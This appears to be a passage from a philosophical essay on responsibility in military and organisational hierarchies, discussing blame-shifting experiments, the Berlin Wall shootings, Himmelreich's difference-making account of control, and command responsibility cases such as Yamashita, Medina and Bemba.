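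The most useful comparison is with the die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair division. In the main experiment, 40% of the Bs who got to choose also chose it, so delegating was about equally risky for the Cs in both versions, though they did not know this. Yet the Cs took more than twice as many points from A when the die had made the unfair choice as when B had. They seem to have blamed A less when B chose because B was a person who could choose freely.

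This shows how people punish, but not who deserves blame. Player A did not order B to be unfair, and may have hoped for the opposite. That makes A more like an officer who hands a prisoner to another unit without instructions than one who orders the prisoner shot, and it may be quite reasonable to treat such a person more leniently. The rules also limited punishment to seven points, so anyone who took all seven from B had none left for A, whereas we can resent both an officer and a soldier as much as each deserves.

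People also punish intermediaries who could have done nothing to help. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, reports a version in which the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Players punished the intermediary more, and the first player less, than when the first player chose one of those outcomes directly. It is hard to believe that the intermediary deserved this. Using an intermediary also does not always protect the decision maker from punishment. Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame?*, had either the decision maker or a spokesperson announce the decision. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both of them more often and more heavily for unfair decisions that the spokesperson announced.

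The most important result for commanders may be that people delegated much more often when somebody could punish them. A superior who hands a prisoner to a brutal patrol so that others will blame the patrol must already have a good idea of what will happen. If he also wants it to happen, he is fully to blame for it on Blomberg's argument, and his attempt to avoid blame is evidence against him.

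## Control by making a difference in a chain of command

On the night of 5 February 1989, Chris Gueffroy, a twenty-year-old waiter, tried to cross the Berlin Wall with a friend. They had heard, wrongly, that East German border guards no longer had orders to shoot fugitives. According to Chronik der Mauer, an online history of the Wall, the two men set off an alarm, ran from two guards who were shooting at them, and came under fire from two more. One guard, about forty metres away, crouched and shot at Gueffroy's feet. When Gueffroy stayed standing, the guard aimed higher and hit him in the heart. The friend was injured but survived.

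In January 1992 a Berlin court sentenced the gunman to three and a half years in prison for manslaughter. It gave another guard a suspended sentence for attempted manslaughter, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *East German Border Guards Are Convicted*. The Federal Court of Justice overturned the gunman's sentence, and in 1994 Berlin's regional court gave him a suspended sentence of two years. In its judgment, *Urteil des Landgerichts Berlin in der Strafsache gegen Mike S. und Ingo H.* (1994), the court counted in his favour that he had acted on orders and stood at the very bottom of the military hierarchy. At most, he could have aimed to miss, or refused the order and risked disciplinary action.

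German courts also convicted three East German leaders for several deaths at the border, including Gueffroy's, as the European Court of Human Rights recounts in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001). Heinz Kessler, the defence minister, received seven and a half years in prison, his deputy Fritz Streletz five and a half, and Egon Krenz, who briefly led the country in late 1989, six and a half. The courts treated them as "indirect principals", who commit a crime through somebody else. Kessler and Streletz had sat on the National Defence Council. The Federal Court of Justice held that the council's decisions were a precondition for the orders given at the border, and that both men knew the guards would obey.

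Most people would agree that the gunman and the leaders were all responsible for Gueffroy's death. It is harder to say what control each of them had over it, a puzzle that Himmelreich (2023) uses the case to introduce in *Difference-making and the control relation that grounds responsibility in hierarchical groups*. On *production* theories of causation, a cause brings about its effect by passing on something such as force, as when one billiard ball hits another. The guard's bullet caused the death in this sense, but it is hard to see what force a meeting in East Berlin passed on to Gueffroy. On the simplest *dependence* theory, an effect would not have happened without its causes. This theory easily counts the council as a cause. But if the gunman had refused, another guard might well have fired, and an officer who refused to pass on the orders would presumably have been replaced by somebody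 willing to do so. The simplest dependence theory therefore seems to leave out almost everyone below the top.

Himmelreich wants one account of control for everybody in the chain. He limits it to groups with three features. First, authority is *asymmetric*, since superiors direct subordinates and not usually the reverse. Second, there is *functional dependence*, meaning subordinates generally do what their superiors tell them. Third, there is *redundancy*, because each superior has several subordinates, any of whom could carry out an order. Colonel Brandt's militiamen saluted him but took their instructions from somebody else. He had authority without functional dependence, so the account is not meant to cover his case.

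### The conditions for making a difference

Himmelreich takes his notion of difference-making from Christian List and Peter Menzies, who developed it to explain how mental states can be causes. Suppose that an agent *a* has an intention *i* and that an outcome *x* occurs. For a commander, *i* can stand for an order. Then *a* makes a difference to *x* if and only if:

1. if *a* were to have *i*, *x* would occur (the positive conditional); and
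2. if *a* were not to have *i*, *x* would not occur (the negative conditional).

We test these conditionals by considering possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone, and we look only at the nearby ones, where circumstances are much as they actually were. On the standard theory, no other world is as close to the actual world as itself, so the positive conditional is true automatically, since *a* did have *i* and *x* did occur. Himmelreich lets other worlds count as equally close, so the positive conditional holds only if *x* occurs in all the nearby worlds where *a* has *i*, and a lucky success is not enough. He applies much the same test to autonomous weapons, under the name robust tracking control.

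The positive conditional prevents us from attributing too much control to people. Edward, the only knife sharpener in town, sharpens Giulia's kitchen knives. He foresees that she might cut herself, and she does. She would not have done so if he had left the knives blunt, so the negative conditional holds. But in other nearby worlds he sharpens them and she is more careful, so the positive conditional is false and Edward does not make a difference to her injury. We can't excuse him on grounds of ignorance, because he foresaw the danger.

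The philosopher David Lewis gave a more extreme example. He writes a strong reference for a student, who gets the job. A rejected candidate takes up another career, meets a partner through it and has children. Those children would not have been born if Lewis had written a weaker letter. But it would be absurd to say he controlled their births, since he could hardly have relied on his letter to bring them about.

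Himmelreich describes the knife case as one of intervening agency, because Giulia's handling of the knife comes between Edward's work and the injury. But both conditionals concern only whether the outcome reliably follows, not whether anyone chooses freely, so a commander whose soldiers reliably obey can make a difference to what they freely do. Himmelreich can therefore reject the autonomy doctrine, on which a second person's free act ends the first person's responsibility, and still explain why the doctrine seems right about Edward.

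### Anne, Bert and Collin

Himmelreich's main example is a commander, Anne, who orders her soldiers to shoot an innocent man, Collin. Each soldier goes to a post. Collin passes Bert's post first, and Bert shoots him. Bert knew that another soldier would have done it if he had refused, and the penalty for refusing was too mild to excuse him. Let Ben be the soldier who would have taken his place. Anne is replaceable too, because an officer called Ashley would have given the order if Anne had not. To keep the cases apart, suppose that Ashley would have used her own soldiers. There are then three kinds of nearby world to consider:

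| Nearby world | Someone shoots Collin | Someone shoots Collin on Anne's order | Bert shoots Collin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne gives the order and Bert shoots (what actually happens) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anne gives the order, Bert refuses and Ben shoots | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anne refuses, Ashley gives the order and Ashley's soldier shoots | Yes | No | No |

Someone shoots Collin in all three worlds, so neither Anne nor Bert could have prevented that by refusing. But Anne makes a difference to whether someone shoots him *on her order*, because this happens in both worlds where she gives the order and not in the world where she refuses. Similarly, Bert makes a difference to whether Bert himself shoots Collin. Anne doesn't make a difference to whether Bert shoots him, because she could have prevented it by refusing but could not ensure it. If she gives the order, Ben may be the soldier who shoots.

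Without Ashley, nobody would shoot Collin in the case in the last row, so Anne would make a difference to whether anyone shoots him.

The officer whom Major Lund would have overruled is in Anne's position. He makes a difference to whether the prisoner dies on his order, but not to whether the prisoner dies. An advantage over Fischer and Ravizza's account is that we don't need to decide whether Lund's order would have been a triggering event. The drawback is that the officer lacks control over whether the prisoner dies, which is what the prisoner's family care most about. Carl Ginet accepted a similar result for the assassin with a backup.

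### Whether responsibility rises with rank

Himmelreich represents an outcome as the set of possible worlds in which it occurs. One outcome is *nested* in another if the other occurs in all the same worlds and in further ones. In the table, someone shoots Collin on Anne's order in every world where Bert shoots him, and also in the world where Ben does, so Bert's outcome is nested in Anne's. Anne's is nested in the broader outcome that someone shoots Collin, to which her own superior may make a difference. Each level of the hierarchy therefore has a corresponding outcome, with the broadest at the top.

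This works less well if Ashley would otherwise have taken over Anne's team and Bert would have shot Collin for Ashley. Bert would then shoot Collin even in a world where Anne gives no order, so his outcome would no longer be nested in hers. Himmelreich assumes that outcomes do not overlap in this way. We could also avoid the overlap by describing Bert's outcome more narrowly, as his shooting Collin on Anne's order.

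Himmelreich uses nesting to explain a claim from the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to extermination camps. In 1961 a court in Jerusalem held that a criminal's closeness to the actual killer made no difference to his responsibility. It said that, in general, "the degree of responsibility increases" as we move from the person holding the weapon up to the higher ranks.

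To measure degrees of responsibility, Himmelreich starts with an outcome and assigns a degree of 1 to an agent who has full control over it and full information. Someone with the same information who makes a difference only to a nested outcome has less control, and so a degree below 1. If we start with the outcome that someone shoots Collin on Anne's order, Anne gets 1 and Bert gets less. Himmelreich does not say how much less, and he sets aside differences in what the two intended. He uses the method only to compare people with their own superiors or subordinates.

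The comparison depends heavily on which outcome we start with. If we start with the outcome that Bert shoots Collin, Bert has full control over it, while Anne can prevent it but not ensure it. Bert should then get 1 and Anne less. Himmelreich acknowledges that subordinates usually have more power than their superiors to fine-tune a result, and says that he is measuring the power to prevent one. But if Ashley is waiting, Anne can't prevent Collin's death any more than Bert can. She can only prevent it from happening on her order. She unsurprisingly has more control over that than Bert does, but this doesn't show that she is more to blame for the death.

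The number of victims often better explains the cases that make the court's claim attractive. The Jerusalem court said that each train Eichmann sent, with a thousand people on board, made him an accomplice in a thousand murders. It added that his responsibility for them was not one iota less than that of the person who pushed the victims into the gas chambers. This implies only that he was at least as responsible as the killer for any one victim. But he was responsible for far more victims than most of the people who killed with their own hands.

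The sentences for the Wall shootings, which Himmelreich also cites, are hard to compare for the same reason. Kessler was sentenced for seven deaths, Streletz for six and Krenz for four, but the gunman only for Gueffroy's. The Landgericht Berlin expressly left open how far the leaders' misconduct was comparable to causing a death with one's own hands. Its reasons for leniency towards the gunman included his limited freedom of action, but also his years of indoctrination and his mistaken belief, which it thought avoidable, that he was allowed to shoot. Himmelreich does not claim that control is the only explanation, and accepts that superiors may also be more responsible because what they do is worse.

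Ordinary people also seem to assign blame by rank. In *With great(er) power comes great(er) responsibility* (2025), researchers asked people in China, Germany, Poland, the United Arab Emirates and the United States about two agents who make a decision together. In all five countries, people blamed the higher-ranking agent more. But the higher-ranking agents also had stronger duties to care for others, so control may not have been the reason.

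A superior can also be less responsible than her subordinates. Himmelreich imagines a mafia captain who tells her associates to "get rid of Collin" without saying how. They could order him to leave Chicago for ever, poison him, shoot him or torture him to death. If they choose torture, Himmelreich thinks they are more responsible than the captain, because she ensured only that Collin would be gone, while they could have chosen an option that left him alive.

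The captain's vague wording alone doesn't protect her, though. Suppose these associates torture everyone they are told to get rid of, and would have left Collin alone without her order. Then they torture him in all the nearby worlds where she gives the order and in none where she doesn't, so she makes a difference to the torture. If she also knows that they do this, she is hardly less to blame than a captain who explicitly orders torture.

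Lack of information can have a similar effect. Soldiers in the field often know much more than their commanders about what an order will do, and may be unable to tell them in time. The commander, who has the most control, then lacks information that the soldiers have. Himmelreich concedes that it may be hard to find anyone in such a group who is fully responsible.

### Rival explanations

Christopher Kutz explains the effect of rank on responsibility by what people intend. In a company that makes landmines, the vice-president has an "executive" intention, concerned with the success of the whole enterprise, while the shipping clerk has only a "subsidiary" one. Kutz rejects an explanation by degrees of causation because he thinks other moral concerns account for the effect. Himmelreich objects that this ignores the intuitive idea that people's responsibility depends on what they did.

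Kutz can easily explain why being replaceable is no excuse, since having a replacement doesn't change what anyone intends. But people's commitment to an enterprise does not always match their power over it. Suppose the clerk badly wants the landmine business to succeed, while the vice-president is bored and would be just as happy making bicycles. If the vice-president decided to sell mines to a brutal government and the clerk only printed the labels, it would still be odd to hold the clerk more responsible for that decision.

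Larry May also concentrates on intentions, and compares hierarchical groups to conspiracies. He mainly wants to explain how a head of state can be responsible for a collective crime such as genocide. He requires superiors to have a special intent, and bases their responsibility on negligent omissions. Himmelreich replies that superiors are responsible for giving orders at least as much as for failing to act. This seems right about Anne. Her soldiers did exactly what she told them to do, so accusing her of negligent supervision would understate her responsibility.

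Like Himmelreich, Tracy Isaacs starts with what individuals do. On her account, we can redescribe an action in terms of its effects, so Anne's giving the order is also her getting a subordinate to kill Collin. Himmelreich objects that this does not clearly separate what Anne contributed from what Bert did, because we can redescribe both their actions in terms of Collin's death. The redescriptions also need some limit, or Edward's sharpening a knife would also be his injuring Giulia. To set that limit, Isaacs would need a theory of causation or some other way of distinguishing actions, and Himmelreich thinks his conditionals provide this.

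The most serious rival comes from game theory. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, use what lawyers call the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Something is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of conditions that all obtain and are together sufficient for the outcome, but would not be sufficient without it. Suppose three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two would have been enough. No single walker was necessary, because the other two could have lifted it. But each walker belongs to a pair that was sufficient, and neither member of a pair could have lifted the trunk alone. So all three helped to cause the rescue.

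The test handles the military tribunal discussed earlier well, in which five officers voted for an execution that needed three votes. Each officer's vote and any two of the others form a sufficient set, so we don't have to decide which colleagues' votes to set aside. Himmelreich's conditionals handle votes less well, because if one officer had voted against, the prisoner would still have died by decision of the tribunal. We could say that the officer made a difference to his dying by a unanimous vote, but it is hard to see why that should matter to anyone.

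This matters for the Wall because the leaders belonged to committees. The Federal Court of Justice called the decisions of the National Defence Council a necessary precondition, but this does not imply that any one member's agreement was necessary. Krenz also took part in decisions of the Political Bureau, which had twenty-two full members by 1986. Himmelreich allows for a board at the top of a hierarchy, but his main account covers only groups in which each position belongs to one person. To draw a conclusion about Krenz from one about the council, we need something like the example of the walkers and the tree trunk.

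Braham and van Hees also have a good answer to the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. In their case *Two Snipers*, two snipers shoot a victim at the same moment, and the second would have shot no matter what the first did. The first sniper could not have saved the victim, but he could have avoided being a cause of the death. They define the *avoidance potential* of a course of action as the number of feasible situations in which it would not be a cause of the outcome. They hold people responsible only if they could reasonably have chosen a course with a higher avoidance potential. Bert could have done so by refusing.

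Braham and van Hees admit that the test has trouble with conditional plans, which are common in hierarchies. In their example, one assassin poisons a victim. A second plans to shoot the victim only if the first has not used the poison, and so never shoots. The second assassin's plan is sufficient for the death, because the victim dies whatever the first assassin does, so the second assassin counts as a cause. By similar reasoning, if Ben will shoot whenever Bert refuses, Ben may count as a cause of Collin's death without firing. Braham and van Hees suggest applying the test to what people actually did, in a model that represents the order of events, but they do not develop this idea.

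That would remove Ben, but Anne may be harder to include. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) makes the related criticism that their use of game theory produces a test too simple to handle indirect causation. Bert's shot was enough to kill Collin, so Anne's order isn't a necessary part of a set that contains the shot. We could instead use a set that contains the order and the soldiers' readiness to obey it, but that readiness is a conditional plan. Himmelreich's account is therefore better suited to orders, and theirs to votes.

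In *Degrees of Causation* (2009), Braham and van Hees say that a person's degree of responsibility depends on their initiative, authority, gains and how voluntarily they acted, as well as on their causal contribution. On that view, Anne could be more responsible than Bert even if they contributed equally to the death.

### Outcomes that look made to fit

Himmelreich admits that such outcomes may look contrived, since people do not normally distinguish Collin's being shot from his being shot on Anne's order. He replies that they express the natural idea that a hierarchy leaves its members some choices and removes others. Bert, for example, can choose not to shoot but cannot choose whether Collin is shot. Peter van Inwagen drew a similar distinction earlier, when he pointed out that Caesar's being murdered, his being stabbed and his being poisoned are different states of affairs. Himmelreich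 also argues that the account is not circular, because we can explain "by Bert" without mentioning agency, for example by saying that the bullet came from Bert's gun.

The larger worry is that such outcomes are too easy to find. Joan could only deflect a missile to another part of Washington, but she makes a difference to whether it hits Washington after she deflects it. This outcome includes the bombing of Washington, just as Bert's includes the death of Collin. Yet Bert seems responsible for a death, while Joan doesn't seem responsible for the bombing.

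Himmelreich discusses a similar case. A soldier, Bill, stands in the way of the normal guns in the armory, so Bert kills Collin with a "brutal" gun, which causes a slow and painful death. Bill makes a difference to whether Collin is killed with a brutal gun. Himmelreich replies that making a difference is only one ground of responsibility, so Bill need not be responsible at all, and if he is, he is less responsible than Bert. We can say the same about Joan. But then something else must explain why Bert is responsible for a death when Joan is not responsible for a bombing. The obvious explanation is that Bert's bullet killed Collin, while Joan only redirected a missile already on its way.

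If so, Himmelreich still needs a fact about how the death actually came about. That fact enters when we choose to test for a death "by Bert" or "on Anne's order". For Bert, it is roughly what a production theory would pick out, and for Anne, it is that Bert acted because of what she said. The two conditionals then show that each of them could have avoided being involved in this way. This is useful, but we still need an account of how an order leads to a death.

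A second objection is that Anne surely has some responsibility for Bert's shooting Collin, especially if she knew that Bert would do it. Himmelreich answers that she could not have known this, because Bert was not necessarily going to be the one who shot. But what we know need only be true, not necessarily true. A mother can know that her son will come to lunch on Sunday, even though he could decide to stay at home.

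Himmelreich has a better answer when Anne thinks it only likely that Bert will shoot. She makes a difference to an outcome in which Bert is highly likely to shoot Collin, and Himmelreich thinks this makes the objection seem plausible. Blomberg would go further and hold her responsible for Bert's killing of Collin, because she intended the death and her order led to it in roughly the way she expected.

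This matters little for Collin, since Anne is responsible in either case for his being shot on her order. It matters more for Bert. If Bert later complains that Anne made a murderer of him, replying that she only made it highly likely is a weak defence. Adding that she never cared which soldier did it may be fair, but it hardly helps her.

### Soldiers who might refuse

So far, someone has been certain to shoot Collin if Anne gives the order. Himmelreich now allows for a small chance that all the soldiers refuse. No soldier can save Collin alone, because any one of the others could still shoot him. Himmelreich compares them to five people who can rescue a drowning child only if they all help. Each soldier may be responsible for not taking steps towards a joint refusal, so Bert may have to explain why he didn't talk to Ben beforehand. The soldiers may also be responsible together for not refusing.

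The possibility of mutiny also affects whether Anne makes a difference. If the soldiers refuse in even one nearby world where she gives the order, the positive conditional is false, and she does not make a difference to Collin's being shot on her order. Himmelreich responds by using outcomes that include some risk, so that Anne makes a difference to an outcome containing many worlds in which one of the soldiers shoots Collin and a few in which they mutiny. He accepts that such outcomes need more discussion.

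He needs them for the Gueffroy case too. Gueffroy's friend ran alongside him under the same orders and the same fire, and lived. So the orders did not ensure that a fugitive would die, and a slightly different shot might have left Gueffroy alive. The leaders did reliably cause guards to shoot at people who tried to cross. But if we apply the positive conditional strictly, the leaders did not make a difference to Gueffroy's death, and perhaps the gunman didn't either.

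But once we allow for risk, it is harder to exclude the knife sharpener, because Edward reliably brings about a risk that Giulia will cut herself. We cannot exclude him just because the risk is small, since Blomberg's murderer with the elaborate machine is still to blame if the machine works, however easily it could have failed. The important difference is that the murderer is trying to kill someone and Edward is doing a useful job. Reliability therefore seems to matter less for superiors who intend harm than Himmelreich's conditionals suggest.

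The same problem is more obvious when soldiers often disobey. Suppose two captains each order a soldier to shoot a prisoner, and both soldiers obey. The first captain's company always obeys her, while the second captain's company ignores about half of her orders. On the strict test, only the first captain makes a difference to her prisoner's death. But the second captain wanted her order obeyed and it was, so it would be absurd to excuse her because her soldiers might have ignored it.

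Disobedience is a better excuse for a captain who, like Brandt, gives the right order and is ignored. If her soldiers would have shot the prisoner whatever she said, she could not have prevented his death that night. But she may have had months to restore discipline or remove her worst soldiers. Himmelreich takes a group's structure as given, though he considers a superior's power to set it up or change it crucial to command responsibility. We therefore need more than his two conditionals to decide whether a captain who let discipline collapse is to blame for a killing she could no longer prevent.

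## Failing to prevent or punish, and what a superior should have known

In February 1945 Japanese troops murdered tens of thousands of civilians in Manila. General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines, was in the mountains well to the north. That autumn American prosecutors charged him with failing to control his men, not with ordering the murders or knowing about them. A military commission sentenced him to death, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused to intervene. It held that commanders must take whatever measures are within their power, and appropriate in the circumstances, to protect prisoners and civilians.

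Two justices dissented. Frank Murphy objected that nobody had accused Yamashita of taking part in the crimes, ordering them or even knowing of them. He wrote that American forces had done all they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and break up his army, and were now condemning him for the disorder that followed. Wiley Rutledge mostly criticised the trial's procedure, but he also refused to hold one man guilty of a whole army's crimes unless that man had taken part in them or had knowingly failed to stop them when he had the duty and the power to do so.

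An American court martial later applied something close to Rutledge's condition. In March 1968 Captain Ernest Medina's company murdered several hundred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam while he was close by. At his trial in 1971 the judge told the panel that Medina was responsible for failing to stop his men only if he actually knew that they were killing civilians or were about to. Medina said he had found out too late, and the panel acquitted him after deliberating for about an hour.

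The two verdicts are hard to reconcile. Medina had far more control over his company that morning than Yamashita had over the troops in Manila, so if control were all that mattered, Medina should have been easier to convict. If a superior must also have known of the crimes, the commission should not have sentenced Yamashita to death without finding that he knew.

### Article 28 and the Bemba case

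Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, tries to state the conditions exactly. It makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by their forces if:

1. they had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over those forces;
2. the crimes happened as a result of their failure to exercise control properly;
3. they knew that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known; and
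4. they failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to submit the matter to the competent authorities.

The requirement of effective control excludes a figurehead like Colonel Brandt, whose men ignore him. The third condition is harder to meet for civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

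Robinson (2020), in *Exploring justice in extreme cases*, argues that such a rule adds the "should have known" standard to the rest of international criminal law. This standard covers commanders who did not know what their troops were doing because they had seriously neglected to find out. Commanders who order a crime are already guilty of ordering it. If they know about a crime and let it happen, a court can usually convict them of aiding it by omission, because they had a duty to step in.

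The court divided mainly over the fourth condition in its best-known case under Article 28. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who led his own armed movement, sent troops into the Central African Republic in 2002 to help its president put down a rebellion. The troops murdered, raped and looted while Bemba stayed mostly in Congo. The trial judges convicted him unanimously in 2016, but the Appeals Chamber acquitted him in June 2018 by three votes to two.

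The majority held that many of the criminal acts fell outside the charges. It also thought the trial judges had judged Bemba's measures unfairly. He had set up inquiries, and there was evidence that he had written to the Central African prime minister about an investigation. The trial judges had given him little credit, partly because they thought he was protecting his movement's reputation. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating crimes in another country. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction.

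The majority was right that a selfish motive does not make a measure inadequate. If a commander court-martials a rapist only because a newspaper has the story, the court martial may still protect others from him. Motive matters when it affects what the commander does. A commander who cares only about the press may choose an inquiry that looks thorough but finds nothing, which would hardly be a reasonable measure.

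The judges also disagreed about causation, but they split differently. By Robinson's count of the separate opinions, three of the five judges held that the commander's failure must have contributed to the crimes. These were the two dissenters and Judge Eboe-Osuji, who had voted to acquit. The other two judges in the majority held that no such contribution was required, and the judgment did not decide the question.

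### Crimes that were already over

The tribunals that the United Nations set up for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s worked under different wording. Their statutes made superiors responsible if they knew, or had reason to know, that a subordinate was about to commit a crime *or had done so*, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it or punish the culprit. The judges did not require the superior's failure to have contributed to the crime. Robinson thinks that this led them into a contradiction, because they accepted the premises of the following argument and rejected its conclusion:

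1. Nobody is a party to a crime without having contributed to it.
2. Command responsibility makes superiors parties to their subordinates' crimes.
3. Therefore command responsibility applies only to superiors whose failures contributed to those crimes.

The judges rejected the conclusion because a failure to punish a crime comes after it and so cannot have helped to cause it, which they took to mean that a rule covering such failures could not require causation. Robinson replies that they were thinking of one crime at a time. Troops who commit one atrocity often commit more. A commander's decision to ignore the first three murders cannot have contributed to them, but it may well contribute to the fourth. On his reading, a failure to punish makes the commander a party only to the later crimes.

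On his reading, Captain Reyes had no part in the death of the prisoner her patrol killed an hour after she took command, because she had neglected nothing when the prisoner died. Suppose she learns of the killing the next morning and locks the report in a drawer to avoid trouble, and the patrol never harms anyone again. She has wronged the prisoner's family and broken the law of war, but she has not become a party to the murder. Under the tribunals' approach, however, a court could convict her as one.

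Even the tribunals would have hesitated to hold Reyes responsible if the killing had taken place an hour before she arrived. In *Hadžihasanović*, prosecutors charged an officer named Kubura over crimes committed before he took up his post, because he had not punished them afterwards. The appeal judges threw out that part of the case by three votes to two, holding that a superior must at least have been in command when the crime took place. Many lawyers called this limit arbitrary. Robinson defends it, pointing out that if contribution doesn't matter, the commander need not even have been born when the crime took place. But if contribution does matter, the majority's limit is in the wrong place, because Reyes contributed no more to a killing an hour after she arrived than to one an hour before.

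One way to escape the contradiction is to treat the commander's failure as a separate offence, as Judge Shahabuddeen, one of the dissenters in *Hadžihasanović*, preferred. Reyes would then be guilty of dereliction of duty rather than of helping to kill anyone. Some judges instead called command responsibility *sui generis*, or in a class of its own, and said that the usual requirement therefore did not apply. This is a weaker solution because it doesn't justify the exception.

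Robinson, who helped to draft a separate offence for Canada, does not object to parliaments creating one, but he complains that the tribunals did not apply one. They sometimes said that they were not charging commanders with their subordinates' crimes, and then convicted them of those crimes. In *Krnojelac*, for example, the judges said this about an official they found guilty of torture and murder. A separate offence would also understate the guilt of a commander whose indifference had encouraged a dozen further murders.

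Some scholars therefore use both ideas. They treat commanders as parties to the crimes they contributed to, and as guilty of dereliction where they contributed to none. Robinson objects that the tribunals' statutes do not read that way. That is a good reason for a judge to hesitate, but it doesn't count against the same distinction in morality, where we often blame people for neglect and only sometimes for its consequences.

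A commander who shrugs at a murder may still seem to become an accomplice to it, partly because the shrug is evidence of her earlier attitude. If the soldiers already knew that she never punished anyone, that attitude may have encouraged them to kill, and she can be to blame for the death. But she is then to blame for the reputation she had before the murder, and would be even if she called the police afterwards. Similarly, an officer who promises a soldier beforehand that nobody will investigate can become a party to what the soldier does, because the promise itself may encourage him.

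The commander's shrug may also be a fresh wrong to the victim, since it treats the death as unimportant. This explains why the family may resent her almost as bitterly as they resent the killer. But this wrong is separate from the killing and does not make her responsible for it. A stranger who read about the murder and laughed would show just as much contempt, and nobody would call him a party to it. The commander is worse than the stranger because she had a duty to deal with the killer.

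### Superiors who never tried

Most commanders accused of failing to prevent a crime say they could not have stopped it. Suppose Colonel Haas hears over the radio that one of his companies is shooting prisoners in a village thirty miles away. He believes he could radio an order to stop, but he doesn't care about the prisoners and goes on with his dinner. Unknown to him, his transmitter failed an hour ago, and no messenger could reach the village in time.

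Haas resembles John, the man on the beach who doesn't bother to save a drowning child and would have been eaten by sharks if he had tried. Fischer and Clarke agree that John may be to blame for not trying to save the child, but is not responsible for the child's not being saved. We should say the same about Haas and the prisoners. People who think that results never affect how blameworthy someone is can add that Haas is just as blameworthy as a colonel with a working radio. But that colonel could have saved the prisoners, so he must also answer for their deaths.

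Clarke's case *Sloth* counts against explaining this by the principle that people are responsible for failing to do something only if they could have done it. In *Sloth* there are no sharks, but somebody is monitoring John's thoughts and would have stopped him from deciding to help if he had seriously considered helping. He never did. John could not have saved the child, yet he seems responsible for not doing so.

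The military version doesn't require mind-reading. Haas's transmitter works, but his chief of staff, who wants the prisoners dead, is sitting beside him. If Haas had shown any concern, the chief of staff would have convinced him that the shooting was over. Haas shows none, so the chief of staff never has to lie. Few people would excuse Haas just because the chief of staff was ready to lie to him.

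Fischer explains the difference by extending his two-stage account, which covers control over consequences, to omissions. A *simple* omission is a failure to move one's body, such as failing to pick up a handset. Only the first stage, which concerns the person's own reasoning, applies to it. A *complex* omission, such as failing to save the prisoners, also involves the second stage, which requires that some other movement would have led to a different result. Haas passes the first stage in both versions. He fails the second when the transmitter is dead, because picking up the handset would have changed nothing, but passes it when the chief of staff is beside him, because an order would have saved the prisoners.

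Broken equipment excuses a commander less often than this may suggest, because the second stage requires only one alternative that would have worked. If a helicopter had been standing outside and Haas could have reached the village in ten minutes, he would be responsible for the deaths he could have prevented by flying there. But taken literally, the test makes responsibility too easy to establish. Perhaps the company would have stopped if Haas had rung a particular farmhouse where its captain was drinking. Haas had no reason to think of the farmhouse, so blaming him for not ringing it would be unfair. Article 28 handles such cases better because it requires only reasonable measures.

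Clarke has a different worry, about Fischer and Ravizza's claim that what a person actually does at the time fully constitutes a simple omission. If someone omits to raise his arm while waving it at his side, first quickly and then slowly, the omission is not first quick and then slow. A person can also omit to meet a friend because he has fallen asleep, when he is neither moving nor deliberately keeping still.

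This matters for commanders because neglect often lasts for months and involves no particular act. Fischer says that the mechanism behind an omission is the one that produces what the person does instead. But a colonel who forgets about his prisoners for half a year does many other things in that time, such as sleeping, eating and planning offensives. It would be odd if his responsibility for their condition depended on which of these he was doing when one of them died. His responsibility depends on whether he could have remembered them during those months and whether it was his job to.

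### When two superiors fail at once

Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, raises a harder problem. Two people work in separate rooms of a chemical plant. A leak will cause an explosion unless both press their buttons at the same moment. Each knows this but independently decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. Neither could have prevented the explosion alone, because the other was not going to press their button. In a second version, a machine replaces one of the workers, and it jams.

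Sartorio argues that the worker is responsible for the explosion in the first version but not in the second, although his own omission caused it in neither. The steps are roughly these:

1. Each of the two lazy workers is responsible for the explosion. Otherwise each could escape responsibility because the other had also behaved badly, and nobody would be responsible for a disaster that happened because both of them did wrong.
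2. When the machine jams, the worker's omission doesn't cause the explosion. If it did, we would have to count omissions as causes however many obstacles stood in the way. Failing to carry an umbrella in Wisconsin could then cause a plant to die in Argentina, since the plant might have lived if the umbrella had been carried and somebody had been disposed to respond by flying out to water it.
3. Whether a person or a machine failed to press the other button makes no difference to what the first worker's omission causes.
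4. So his omission doesn't cause the explosion when there are two workers either, and yet he is responsible for it.

She argues that the two workers' joint failure to press *both* buttons caused the explosion, and that each worker is responsible for that failure. She compares this to someone who offends people by failing to clap after a concert. It would be strange to ask whether the left hand or the right hand gave the offence. She concludes that people are responsible for an outcome only if they are responsible for something that caused it, which need not be an act or omission of their own.

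Armies often require two officers to act together. Suppose an allied militia is burning a village and will withdraw only if both an army colonel and the militia's liaison officer sign a recall order. Both officers know about the burning, and each separately decides to wait until morning. If Sartorio is right, neither can excuse himself by saying that the other would not have signed. If the liaison officer had signed but his fax machine had jammed, the colonel would, by luck, be to blame only for not trying to stop the burning.

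It seems justified to excuse the colonel when a machine jams but not when a colleague is negligent. In the second case, both officers have failed in a duty, and their failures together let the village burn. Clarke thinks it should not matter whether a person or a machine creates the obstacle in his own cases of blocked rescue and escape, but in those cases the other person only stands ready to interfere.

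The argument doesn't extend so easily to a commander whose troops would have ignored him. Suppose Haas's transmitter works but the company has decided to disregard any order to stop. If we excuse Haas for the deaths, the soldiers who did the shooting are still responsible. The main reason for blaming both lazy workers, that otherwise no one would be to blame, therefore doesn't apply to Haas.

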